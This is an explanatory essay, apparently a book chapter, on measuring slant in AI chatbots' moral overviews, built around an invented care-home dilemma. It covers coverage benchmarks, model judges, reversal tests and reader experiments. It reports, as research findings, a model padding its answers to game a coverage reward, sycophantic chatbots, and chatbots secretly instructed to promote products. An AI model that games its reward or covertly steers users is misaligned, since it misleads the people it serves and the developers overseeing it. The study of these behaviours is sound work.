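In practice, raising one score can also lower the other. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, used a similar pair of measures on creative tasks, such as thinking of new uses for a rope. When they raised the randomness of five models' output, the share of human ideas that the models covered rose from 0.21 to 0.50, but the share of model ideas within the human range fell from 0.97 to 0.92. A second group of people, equal in size, covered only 0.89 of the first group's ideas, so a coverage of 1 is an unrealistic target. For Ruth, an auditor could ask a second nurse, a second social worker and a few more families for their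 reasons. If together they come up with ten of the twelve reasons, 0.83 is a fairer ceiling.

### What each option gets

An overall coverage score can hide a slant. Overview A would score 0.42 and Overview B 0.50, about the same as the chatbot's answer, though the two overviews lean in opposite directions. Splitting the counts by option is more informative:

| Count | For the move | For home |
|---|---|---|
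| Considerations from the reference set, in this answer | 4 of 5 | 1 of 4 |
| Words, in this answer | 96 | 41 |
| Hedges, in this answer | 1 | 2 |
| Answers that open with a reason for this option, out of 40 | 30 | 10 |

The move gets 70% of the words because the answer gives six reasons for it, counting the two that aren't in the reference set. Those reasons get 16 words each on average and the promise gets 41, so the promise has enough space. The answer's slant comes from selection. The remedy is to add the missing reasons for home, and trimming the sentences about the move would make the answer worse. Three hedges are too few to show whether the gap in hedging is a habit or an accident, so the auditor should count the hedges in all 40 answers before drawing a conclusion.

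The opening reasons are easier to judge. If the chatbot were equally likely to open with either option, the probability of a split at least as lopsided as 30 to 10, in either direction, would be:

$$p = 2\sum_{k=30}^{40}\binom{40}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{40} \approx 0.002$$

At even odds, such a split would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. Even odds may be the wrong baseline, because the reference set has five reasons for the move and four for home. If the chatbot picked its opening at random from those nine, the probability would be about 0.9%, which is still low. A smaller batch would be much weaker evidence, since at least eight openings out of ten would favor the same option by chance about 11% of the time.

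The test shows a pattern in the chatbot's answers, and the auditor still has to decide whether the pattern is justified. If nearly all of the 30 answers open with the night walks, the chatbot may simply be putting the most urgent matter first, but urgency would not explain the order if many of them opened with the trained carers.

It also helps to count how many of the 40 answers mention each consideration. Suppose all 40 mention the night walks, but only nine mention alarms, night sitters or respite stays, and only four mention that a permanent move is hard to undo. The 40 answers might cover the whole reference set between them, but Ruth reads only one, so she has a 31 in 40 chance of reading nothing about alarms, night sitters or respite stays.

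### Whose views are in the reference set

The twelve considerations came from a handful of imaginary interviews. Researchers have built larger reference sets by surveying the public or asking experts.

*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces OvertonBench, a test that turns Sorensen and colleagues' idea of covering every reasonable answer into a score. The researchers surveyed 1,208 people in the US, a sample matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity and balanced by political party. The test has 60 questions, 15 political and 45 on subjects such as work, religion and family. Each participant took three. For each, they wrote their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' answers represented it, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. The researchers then grouped people who voted alike and treated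 each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if the group's average rating of it is at least 4, or "mostly represented".

Poole-Dayan and colleagues found six viewpoints on a question about gun control, for example. An answer that covered only the demand for stricter laws and one mixed position would score 2/6 = 0.33. They also calculate a score weighted by the share of participants who held each view. Here it would be about 0.66, because 61% held the first view and 5% the second.

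The eight models, all from 2025 or earlier, scored 0.39 on average. An answer that covered a single viewpoint would average about 0.17. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models covered it would raise the score to only 0.69. On the weighted score, only DeepSeek V3 beat a hypothetical answer that covered just the most popular viewpoint.

These scores measure something slightly different from the coverage in Ruth's audit. An answer can mention a group's view and still not satisfy its members, perhaps because it gives the view half a sentence or spends too long on the opposing one. Viewpoints are also broader than considerations. People who would keep Ruth's father at home because of the promise might vote much like people who fear the distress of a move, so an answer could cover their shared viewpoint without mentioning night sitters.

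Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier study of perceived political slant. Models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted to readers (the correlation between coverage and perceived neutrality was −0.41). The comparison covers only seven models, which is too few to establish a trend. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that a bland, centrist answer can look neutral because it leaves out minority views.

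*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* takes its reference set from discussions people had already held, instead of recruiting participants, and splits them into separate claims. The study found that models covered fewer of the claims once the user had revealed a belief, which is a good reason to audit Ruth's question with and without a sentence about which way she is leaning.

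*MoReBench* scores answers to 1,000 dilemmas against 23,018 criteria written by philosophers. Each dilemma has at least 20 criteria, and a second expert reviewed every list. The writers gave each criterion a weight from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). An answer gets full marks if it meets every positively weighted criterion and no negatively weighted one. Only about 39% of the criteria concern identifying the relevant considerations. Others reward practical guidance, and the researchers fault two Claude models for offering a "nuanced compromise" instead of concrete steps. Anyone using the test on overviews that give no verdict should therefore score the criteria about identifying considerations separately.

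*MoReBench* also tested whether its scoring criteria favour one side, using a method any audit could copy. For 30 of the dilemmas, some experts wrote high-quality reasoning for one conclusion and others wrote equally careful reasoning for the opposite one. The two sets scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference well within chance, so the criteria don't seem to favour one side overall, though individual dilemmas could still tilt in opposite directions and cancel out. Even these expert answers scored far below a perfect 1, which is another reason not to expect perfect coverage from a chatbot.

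Each source leaves people out. OvertonBench had about 60 participants for each question, so a view that 2% of Americans hold would have had one supporter on average, and views common only outside the US would probably not have appeared at all. Of the 53 experts behind *MoReBench*, 83% were from the US, the UK or Canada, 74% were men, and none were from Africa or the Middle East. Few philosophers will know that some care homes refuse trial stays, though they may be good at spotting conflicts of duty. Neither source is likely to include anyone in the position of Ruth's father.

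Little research fills these gaps. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralism in AI and found only four that met their criteria for measuring the coverage of human viewpoints. All four used a general population as the reference, and none compared countries or social groups. For a private dilemma, a dozen interviews with the right people are probably more useful than a large national survey.

### How far to trust a model as judge

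Splitting and matching 40 answers by hand takes days, so auditors usually give the job to another model. In *PERSPECTRA*, a benchmark built from arguments on 100 controversial topics, models overestimated how many viewpoints a text contained, which would unfairly lower validity in Ruth's audit. They also misread concessions. In "Care homes do have staff at night, but you promised", a model might treat the first half as a reason for the move and give it the same standing as the promise.

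Matching can also go wrong when several paraphrases match the same item. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, accept a match only if each sentence is the other's closest counterpart, and then remove both from the pool. If an answer says in three ways that a home is safer at night, only one of the three can match the item about night walks.

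For *MoReBench*, two experts independently checked whether answers met the criteria, and they agreed well (a kappa of 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The best model judge, GPT-5, had an F1 score of 77 out of 100 when its decisions were compared with the experts'. F1 penalises both missed criteria and false matches. An open model, GPT-oss-120b, scored 76 at about an eightieth of the cost. Both scores are the judge's worst across several categories of answer, so typical performance was somewhat better. Judges like these are good enough to compare large batches of answers, but not to settle whether one answer to Ruth mentioned her brother.

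Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the human scores and those of their model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. This overstates how well Gemini could replace the survey, because they swapped in its predictions for one model at a time and then ranked all eight again, so seven of the eight scores in each comparison were still human. When all eight models are ranked by Gemini's predictions, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. Most of the disagreement comes from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and Gemini ranked first. Without it, the correlation would be about 0.68.

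In a slant audit, the worst errors are those that affect one side more than the other. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of the reasons for the move but only 80% of the reasons for home, perhaps because people phrase promises in more varied ways. An overview with four reasons on each side would then appear, on average, to have 3.8 for the move and 3.2 for home. To catch this, the auditor can label about 100 sentences by hand, half from each side, and compare the judge's error rates on the two sides. Wu and Bodhwani particularly advise checking a judge against people on perspectives that are likely to be unfamiliar to it.

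### Asking the question the other way round

A reversal test swaps the sides of a question and needs no reference set. Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) used this method in *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*. They told 20 models that the user had belonged to one religion for life and now felt drawn to another, and asked for the model's thoughts. The 14 groups, which included atheists and agnostics, formed 91 pairs. Testing each pair in both directions produced 3,640 answers in total.

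GPT-5.4 rated each answer from 1 (strongly discourages the change) to 7 (strongly encourages it). For each religion r, let J_r be a model's average rating when users wanted to join and L_r its average when they wanted to leave. With R religions and a scale midpoint of 4, two scores describe the model:

$$\text{asymmetry} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}|J_r - L_r| \qquad\qquad \text{supportiveness} = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r}(J_r + L_r - 8)$$

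Asymmetry measures how differently the model treats joining and leaving the same religion. Supportiveness measures how much it encourages whatever the user proposes. A model that encourages every change equally is supportive but not asymmetric, so the two scores distinguish general flattery from bias in how the model treats a religion.

All 20 models showed some asymmetry, and Grok 4.20 showed the most. Every model encouraged joining Catholicism more than leaving it, and leaving Jehovah's Witnesses more than joining. Other patterns depended on the model. Buddhism came out roughly even on average because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured it while Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4 and two others strongly disfavoured it, so someone who asks a single model about becoming a Buddhist may get an answer far from the average. The Claude models tended to discourage changes of any kind, while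 other developers' models tended to encourage them.

The models slanted their answers mostly through selection and wording, since they rarely told anyone whether to convert. One answer called a change of religion "a harmonious spiritual evolution". Another, to a Protestant drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses, listed shunning, social isolation and pressure to conform.

The ratings seem fairly reliable. Six people rated 28 of the answers, and GPT-5.4 was within one point of their consensus in 88% of comparisons. Its ratings differed more from theirs for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the paper is inconsistent about whether GPT-5.4 or the people rated that model's answers as more encouraging. The researchers also varied the question for three models and four religions, for example by having the user say that they had already decided. The ratings changed, but each religion kept roughly its position relative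 to the others.

The asymmetries are harder to interpret. Israelsen and colleagues don't call them all bias, because religions differ in what they demand and in whether they want converts. If a group does shun people who leave, that is useful for a prospective member to know. The differences between models are more suspicious, since the facts about Buddhism are the same for all of them.

The same two scores can be calculated for Ruth's case. The auditor writes one version in which she is leaning towards the move and another in which she is leaning towards home, sends each 40 times, and rates how far each answer encourages her leaning. If the averages are 5.6 and 4.8, they add up to 10.4, which is 2.4 above the neutral total of 8, so the chatbot flatters her either way. The difference of 0.8 is a slant towards the move. Before running the test, the auditor should write down which differences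 between the answers would be legitimate, such as warning her that the move is hard to undo only when she is leaning towards it.

### Developers' own tests

Anthropic tests its models for political even-handedness with pairs of prompts that ask for opposite positions on the same topic. According to eWeek's *Anthropic*, one pair asks the model to argue that the Affordable Care Act strengthens healthcare and then that it weakens it. A model fails if it writes three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The first large release of results, in November 2025, used 1,350 pairs. *Anthropic Releases New Evaluation Showing Claude's Political Even-Handedness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored above GPT-5 and Llama 4, and about level with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4.

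Anthropic had reasons to want a good result. Fortune (2025) noted that the company published the evaluation while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against "woke AI". The main grader was also one of Anthropic's own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. To its credit, the company had GPT-5 regrade 250 of the prompts, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes the disagreements. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Such an answer resembles the shrug in Stray and colleagues' method, which is evenly liked but useless, and an auditor has to tell the grader explicitly to fail it.

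Anthropic's latest even-handedness scores, reported on 14 October 2026, are 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). The site, which is machine-run, could not find how many prompt pairs Anthropic used, who or what graded them, or the margin of error. It ran its own 36 pairs through two of the Claude models, and a judge from outside Anthropic passed between 34 and 36 of them. This is encouraging but weak support for the 99% figure, because even a perfect 36 is compatible with a true pass rate of about 90%. In repeated trials, the site found stronger evidence of uneven answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna than from Claude, for which it retested one pair.

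A score of 99% on political requests is little evidence of whether Ruth's overview is slanted. The test measures whether a model argues either side equally well on request, and Ruth doesn't ask for either side's case. Paired requests are still useful for checking her overview. If the chatbot mentions night sitters when asked to make the case for home but leaves them out when she asks what to do, it can produce that information, so the omission is a matter of selection. The developer can probably fix that with better instructions.

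### Training a model to raise its score

Developers can also train models directly on coverage. Fu and colleagues did this with small open models. Their reference sets came from ValuePrism, a collection of everyday situations with relevant values and duties that a language model wrote and people later checked. During training, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and received a reward for each one, with three parts:

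- coverage of the reference set, worth up to 1.5
- uniqueness, the share of its perspectives that didn't duplicate one another, worth up to 0.3
- correct formatting, worth up to 0.2

Answers to new situations from the same collection were scored from 0 to 100 on how strongly they implied the reference perspectives. Qwen3-8B scored 21 before training and 47 afterwards. Prompting the untrained model to give several perspectives raised its score only to 27, and GPT-5.4, a far larger model, reached 39 with such a prompt. The gain was smaller on an adapted version of OvertonBench, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge. The trained model scored 0.43, the untrained model with the prompt 0.34, and GPT-5.4 0.44. So part of the improvement seems to come from learning to produce the kind of perspective that ValuePrism contains.

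Fu and colleagues also showed how a model can game the score. When they trained a smaller model without the uniqueness reward, its answers kept getting longer during training, and it repeated itself more. The padding didn't improve the researchers' own measure, which was 53.9 without the uniqueness reward and 54.6 with it, on situations with five reference perspectives. When uniqueness counted as much as coverage, the figure fell to 43.7.

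The uniqueness reward blocks repetition, but nothing in the reward measures validity, so a model trained this way could add a new but far-fetched perspective, such as the hospital guess, to Ruth's answer without penalty. The reward doesn't measure balance either, so a model could give five reasons for the move in full sentences and four for staying home in a single list, and get the same reward as a fair answer.

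Padding can also raise scores that people provide. Stray and colleagues point out that the OvertonBench score can only rise as an answer adds perspectives, whereas in practice a new perspective may lose the approval of another group, and long answers are harder to read. *MoReBench* adjusts for length by multiplying a model's score by 1,000 and dividing by the average number of characters in its answers. This can reward short answers that cover less. A model that scores 60 with answers of 2,000 characters gets 30, while one that scores 35 with answers of 500 characters gets 70. For overviews, it is simpler to fix the length in advance, at eight considerations for Ruth, and compare coverage only between answers of that length.

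A developer who trains a chatbot on a coverage score should also keep some questions out of training, as *MoReBench* does by reserving half of its 1,000 dilemmas as a private test set. If the chatbot covers most of the reference set for care homes but only half of the set for a dilemma left out of training, such as whether to tell an elderly parent about a death in the family, it has learned little beyond the list for care homes.

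## Testing the overview on readers

The audit found that one of the chatbot's answers to Ruth gave 70% of its words to the move, but an audit can't show whether those words would change anyone's mind. Readers may ignore some slants and respond to things that no auditor counted. For example, experiments by two research groups found no detectable difference in persuasiveness between advice with good reasons and advice with none, though someone who counts reasons would expect one. Learning how an overview affects readers requires testing it on them.

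### An experiment on Ruth's question

Suppose the auditor suspects that the order of the chatbot's overview tilts readers towards the care home. A test could go like this:

1. Recruit people who have looked after a parent with dementia but face no decision about a care home now.
2. Show them Ruth's message among a few unrelated dilemmas. For each, ask what the person should do, on a nine-point scale that for Ruth runs from 1 (certainly keep him at home) to 9 (certainly move him).
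3. Assign each participant at random to one of three groups. The first reads the chatbot's overview, the second reads the same overview in reverse order, and the third does an unrelated task of the same length.
4. Ask everyone about Ruth again.
5. Ask once more a few weeks later.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in everything except what they read. If the first two groups end up with different ratings, the cause is either the order or chance. This works only if the two versions differ in a single feature. Overviews A and B differ in selection, order and wording, so a gap between their readers' ratings could not be traced to any one of the three.

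Selection is the hardest feature to isolate, because adding a sentence about night sitters also makes the text longer. The writer can keep the two versions the same length by adding a sentence to the other one that repeats something Ruth already said.

People who answer the same question twice don't always give the same answer, so the group with no overview is needed to show how far answers drift on their own. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which some participants saw how other people had judged a dilemma while the control group picked topics from a list.

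A control group also shows how much each version influences readers. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) had people choose between two index funds, one of which always paid more for the amount they had invested. Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. That share rose to 87% when a chatbot promoted the better fund and fell to 34% when it promoted the worse one. Comparing only the two chatbot groups would have shown a gap of 53 points. The group without advice showed that promoting the better fund raised the share by 23 points, while promoting the worse one lowered it by 30.

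Unlike the choice between funds, Ruth's question has no option known to be better, so a shift in readers' views is harder to interpret. Readers who move towards keeping her father at home may have just learned that night sitters exist, which is the kind of thing an overview is meant to teach. A fourth group can help by reading all twelve considerations at length, in an order that varies at random. Their average rating estimates what well-informed people think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with no overview average 5.6, people with the full list average 5.0, and readers of the chatbot's overview average 5.9. In that case, the overview has moved readers away from where fuller information would take them. The benchmark is imperfect because somebody had to write the full list and some participants will skim it.

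The first rating lets the auditor see who changed their answer as well as how far the average moved, which matters because opposite shifts can cancel out. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, between 23% and 60% of ratings didn't change, depending on the condition, so the share of people who moved is worth reporting separately from how far they moved. The drawback is that people may stick to an answer they have already given. The unrelated dilemmas make the first answer harder to remember, and the auditor can also skip the first rating for half the participants to see whether the results change.

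People who are choosing a care home this month would be the most realistic participants, but a slanted overview could harm them, and explaining the slant afterwards may not undo the harm. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), participants chose an e-book with help from a chatbot that secretly promoted certain titles. They could then keep the book or take a dollar instead. After the researchers revealed which titles the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points.

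The later follow-up matters because Ruth will take weeks to decide. Lyu and colleagues found that the shifts caused by one-sided chatbots were mostly still present two weeks later, but the effect of reading an overview once may fade faster. The auditor should check that similar numbers of people return from each group, because if people who disliked the reversed version drop out, the remaining groups are no longer alike.

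A result for Ruth's question may also not apply to other dilemmas. When Landes and colleagues tested AI advice on six everyday dilemmas, they detected an effect in only three. A company that wants to know how its chatbot's overviews affect readers in general should test several dilemmas, with fewer readers for each.

### How many readers

The number of readers needed in each group depends on the smallest effect the auditor wants to be able to detect:

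$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{d^2}$$

Here d is the effect size, α is the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist, and 1 − β is the power, the chance of detecting a real one. Researchers usually set α at 5% and power at 80%, which makes the two z values 1.96 and 0.84 and the numerator about 15.7. For d = 0.50, the average framing effect before correction for missing studies, n is 15.7 / 0.25, or about 63 readers per group. For the corrected effect of d = 0.22, n is 15.7 / 0.0484, or about 324.

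The first rating can cut these numbers. If people's first and second ratings have a correlation of r, an analysis that takes the first rating into account needs only 1 − r² times as many readers. With an invented correlation of 0.7, that is 51%:

| Effect size d | Readers per group | With a first rating (r = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 63 | 32 |
| 0.22 | 324 | 165 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 801 |

Planning without this reduction is safer because nobody knows the correlation in advance. Three groups of 324 make 972 readers. To keep that many if a quarter don't return for the follow-up, the auditor should start with 1,296. At the $2.50 that Wang and colleagues paid for about ten minutes, the first session would cost $3,240 before the recruitment platform's fees, which is very little for a company whose chatbot answers such questions every day.

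An experiment that is too small can make a slanted overview look harmless. With 63 readers per group, a true effect of d = 0.22 would go undetected about three times in four. A developer who wants to claim that order makes no difference should therefore report the range of effects consistent with the data. With 324 readers per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.15 on either side of the estimate, so an observed d of 0.05 is consistent with effects from −0.10 to 0.20.

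Even a shift of 0.22 matters when many people read an overview. If ratings follow a bell curve and readers start out evenly split, it puts about 59% of them on one side of the midpoint. But leanings are easier to change than behaviour, so the follow-up should also ask participants what they would do next, such as ring the home or look up the price of a night sitter.

### The experiments that come closest

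No published experiment appears to have varied only the selection, order or wording of an AI-written moral overview that gives no verdict. The closest study of selection is by Xu and colleagues, who used one-sided search summaries about public health.

Salvi and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing the effect of order. When the chatbot listed the promoted books first and described them in their original, neutral words, participants chose one 26.8% of the time, compared with 20% expected by chance and 22.4% with an ordinary search page that also put those books near the top. When the chatbot showed the same list but had instructions to persuade, the figure rose to 61.2%. What the chatbot wrote therefore affected book choices far more than position, which had a small effect. Ruth's overview has instructions neither to promote a view through order nor to persuade her, and she cares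 far more about the outcome than someone choosing a free e-book.

The remaining evidence comes from experiments in which the AI took a side on a moral question.

### Advice from an early ChatGPT

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl ran the first well-known experiment of this kind (*ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, 2023). Two weeks after ChatGPT's release in 2022, they asked it several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of them, along with either the switch version of the trolley problem or the version in which someone pushes a stranger off a bridge. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

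In both versions, people judged the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it. In the bridge version, where most people usually object to pushing the stranger, the advice changed the majority view. Knowing that the adviser was a chatbot made almost no difference.

The size of the effect is less certain. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 who could later say correctly who had advised them and which side the advice took. They had announced this rule in advance, but people who remember advice may also be those it influenced most. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it measures the gap between the two kinds of advice but not how far each moved people.

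Later findings are broadly similar. In two studies with 1,925 people, Ikeda (2024), *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, though less so when negative emotions drove the decision. People who worried more about making mistakes were more open to both kinds of advice, which plausibly describes Ruth. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), about a third of participants reversed their judgment of a trolley problem after an AI argued against it (32% for the switch and 37% for the footbridge). No participants read counterarguments from a person, so the study doesn't show how much of this was due to the AI.

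To counter the influence they had found, Krügel and colleagues suggested that a chatbot should ideally "provide arguments on both sides, along with a caveat". That is close to a moral overview, but their experiment didn't test this remedy.

Krügel and colleagues' second experiment, with 1,269 people, gives some reason to think that leaving out the verdict might help. They reported it as *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) and later as *Justification optional*. Participants read advice for or against the sacrifice, with or without a supporting argument, and attributed to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. They accepted advice without an argument as readily as advice with one, whichever source it was attributed to. Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers people an easy way out of a dilemma. An overview without a verdict removes that option,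 which might make readers think harder. It might equally make tired readers search the text for a hint of a verdict.

### Deferring or being convinced

Landes and colleagues tested the same question on dilemmas closer to Ruth's. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds that it would fetch $300 online. For each dilemma, GPT-4o had written four sentences arguing for the generous option (keep the promise) and four for the selfish one (take the money). Participants marked their view on a slider from −50 (selfish) to 50 (generous).

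In the first study, 189 British adults read advice on six dilemmas, which the researchers attributed either to ChatGPT or to a fictional philosopher with a doctorate. People who read the selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those of people who read the generous advice. Participants rated the philosopher as more reliable than the chatbot, but the two influenced them equally.

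The second study, with 490 people, tested whether a chatbot's earlier advice affects its influence. Participants judged a dilemma, asked an experimental assistant called AdviceAI two questions of their own, and then judged the dilemma again with its advice shown. For half of them, the researchers had instructed the assistant to give useless answers to their questions. For example, it told one participant with lazy teammates to try interpretive dance and potted plants. These participants rated its answers at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 in the other half. Yet the advice on the dilemma, which was the same for both halves, shifted their judgments just as much.

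Selfish advice changed people's answers more than generous advice did (by 22 points on average, against 15), even though readers thought worse of the chatbot that gave it. Most people's initial answers leaned generous, so selfish advice had more room to change them. Still, the result suggests that approval ratings like those of Stray and colleagues are a poor measure of influence, since advice that readers dislike can change their answers a lot.

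The third study compared reasons. All 663 participants received selfish advice, in one of three versions:

| Version | Example | Average shift on the slider |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | The extra $100 could pay for education or a better computer | About 10 points towards selling online |
| No reasons | A recommendation, then a restatement of the dilemma | About 7 points towards selling online |
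| Absurd reasons | Laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated | About 7 points towards keeping the promise |

The first figure follows from the averages that Landes and colleagues report for the first two versions together. They conclude that readers were deferring to the advice, in that they checked whether it looked good enough and, if it did, moved towards whatever it recommended.

That may be too strong. The difference of about three points between good reasons and none equals a d of roughly 0.1, and the researchers had planned the study to detect 0.25. Good reasons might have a small effect that the experiment missed. The version without reasons also wasn't quite neutral. It called the uncle's offer a "financial transaction" and the higher price a "new opportunity", so some of its influence may have come from its wording.

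If people mainly follow recommendations, an overview without a verdict should be considerably less influential, and the slant in its reasons should matter less than earlier sections suggested. But readers can also infer an unstated recommendation. Ruth might conclude that Overview A recommends moving him, and defer to that. Xu and colleagues' results suggest that a text can influence people without an explicit recommendation, at least on health matters.

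An experiment could separate these possibilities by adding two groups, one that reads Overview A and one that reads Overview A with "I would move him" at the end. If only the second group shifts, removing verdicts protects readers. If both shift equally, the reasons alone influence readers as much as the reasons with a verdict, either by convincing them or by hinting at a recommendation. To learn which, the researcher can ask readers afterwards what they think the overview recommends, and compare the results with those for a version that adds "these points are in no particular order and this is not a recommendation".

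In the third study, one absurd reason could turn readers against the side it supported, so a far-fetched consideration such as the guess about the hospital may do harm out of proportion to its length.

### Why asking readers doesn't work

Asking readers whether an overview influenced them would be much easier. In 2023, Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, and 80% said yes. Only 67% thought the same was true of other participants, and 79% considered themselves more ethical than the others.

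If advice changes one mind in five, four people in five are right to say that it didn't change theirs, so the 80% doesn't prove anything by itself. The judgments that participants said they would have made without the advice are better evidence. If participants could discount the influence of the advice, these judgments would have been the same whichever advice they had read. But the judgments differed with the advice, in most comparisons by as much as the real ones did, so people had come to regard the chatbot's position as their own.

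Ruth's experiment can use the same method. In the invented example from the first section, readers of Overview A rated the move 5.8 and readers of Overview B rated it 5.0. Suppose the researcher then asks them what rating they would have given without the overview, and the averages are 5.7 and 5.1. The gap has shrunk from 0.8 to 0.6, so readers have allowed for only a quarter of it. The method works because it compares groups, so no individual reader has to judge her own case correctly.

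Asking readers directly whether advice influenced them reveals little, as Landes and colleagues' third study shows. Participants in all three groups were about equally likely to say they would have given the same answer regardless of the advice, although two groups had moved towards selling online and the other had moved away from it. People who read good reasons reported rethinking their answer more than people who read none, but any difference in how far they moved was too small to detect.

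People are bad at noticing the influence, as well as at measuring it. When Salvi and colleagues' chatbot actively tried to sell certain books, 22% of participants reported noticing any bias. Most of those participants could name a promoted book, so the difficulty was in noticing the bias at all. When the chatbot only put the promoted books first, almost no one noticed. Satisfaction is also a weak sign of influence. In Greubel and colleagues' experiment, people rated the neutrally presented chatbot's advice 3.75 out of 5 when it had steered them towards the worse fund, compared with 4.08 when it recommended the better one.

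Part of the problem is that the question is about something readers can't observe. Ruth knows what she thinks after reading Overview A, but not what she would have thought after reading Overview B. Questions about the text are more useful, because readers can say whether they understood it, which options they now know about, and which side it seemed to favour. The last answer measures only how the overview comes across, since a text that seems even-handed may still have influenced them.

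### Telling readers about the influence

If readers can't detect influence for themselves, an obvious remedy is to tell them about it, and many people expect this to work. *Nudgeability*, a review of when nudges succeed, describes a common belief that nudges work only "in the dark". *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away*, a field experiment on food choices, gives the usual explanation, that people who learn of an attempt to steer them feel it threatens their freedom and resist.

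The evidence mostly suggests that disclosing a nudge doesn't weaken it. *Defaults at Work*, a study of stand-up working, cites several experiments in which telling people that a nudge was present, how it worked or what it was for didn't significantly reduce its effect. In *Transparent by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) even found that people went along with a digital default more often when its designers had disclosed it, perhaps because this made the designers seem honest. A writer can therefore publicly justify an unavoidable choice, such as putting the night walks first, without necessarily weakening its effect, but disclosing a slant may not protect readers from it.

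A default is a pre-ticked box, however, and has no arguments for a forewarned person to examine. Disclosure might do more for text. The experiments on AI advice offer little support for this so far:

| Disclosure | Who took part | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| "This chatbot is AI" | 2,610 people discussing their own conflicts | Nothing detectable |
| A warning that the chatbot may agree with users even when they are wrong | The same experiment | Trust fell, but influence did not reliably fall |
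| "Sponsored" labels and a warning | People choosing an e-book | Promoted choices went from 61.2% to 55.5%, within chance |
| The bank may profit from the choice | People choosing a fund | Almost nothing |

The first two rows come from *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Sycophantic AI flatters or agrees with its users too readily. The conflicts came from the participants' own lives, which makes this the most realistic of the three experiments. The warning made the chatbot seem less objective, but it didn't reliably change how right people felt about their side of the quarrel or how willing they were to make up. Ibrahim and colleagues worry that such labels offer a false sense of protection. A company could easily point to the fall in trust as proof that its label works.

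Salvi and colleagues' result is less conclusive. The fall of 5.7 percentage points could be due to chance, but plausible effects range from almost no change to a fall of about 12 points. Labels might therefore remove up to about a third of what the sales talk had added. They did raise detection accuracy from 18% to 35%, though that is still low for products with a visible "Sponsored" label.

The investment experiment gives the strongest evidence that a disclosure can have no effect. Greubel and colleagues told some investors that the chatbot was a neutral adviser and others that it was their bank's adviser. They also told the second group that another participant, who played the bank, would receive a bonus that depended on the investor's choice. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 34.4% of the first group and 35.2% of the second chose the better one. When it promoted the better fund,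 the figures were 87.2% and 90.0%. The chatbot's influence in the first group was therefore about 53 points. By a rough calculation from the published standard errors, the disclosure could have reduced that influence by no more than about seven points.

But investors knew that somebody had an interest without knowing which fund paid the bonus, so a careful investor couldn't correct for it. A warning that "this overview may be slanted" would leave Ruth in the same position. She could trust the whole text a little less, but she wouldn't know whether to adjust towards home or towards the move.

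The law requires even less. Greubel and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act generally requires providers to tell people they are dealing with an AI. It doesn't require them to say whose interests the AI serves, and the evidence suggests that the AI label alone changes very little.

### Disclosures that nobody has tested

Several more informative disclosures seem never to have been tried on readers of moral overviews:

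- **Direction.** "This answer gives more space to moving him than to keeping him at home."
- **Omissions.** "This answer leaves out cost and your brother's situation."
- **The ordering rule.** "The most urgent matter comes first."
- **Audit results.** "In 40 answers to this question, this chatbot opened with a reason for the move 30 times."
- **The mirror answer.** A button that shows what the chatbot tells someone who is leaning the other way.

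Naming the omissions and showing the mirror answer look the most promising, because they give Ruth considerations that she can weigh. People who saw a shortened fault tree made poor use of its branch for "all other problems", and a general warning is much like that branch. Krügel and colleagues recommend teaching people to ask a chatbot for alternative arguments, which is similar to showing the mirror answer. Stating the direction could backfire, because some readers would correct too far and others might take "more space to moving him" as a sign that moving him is right.

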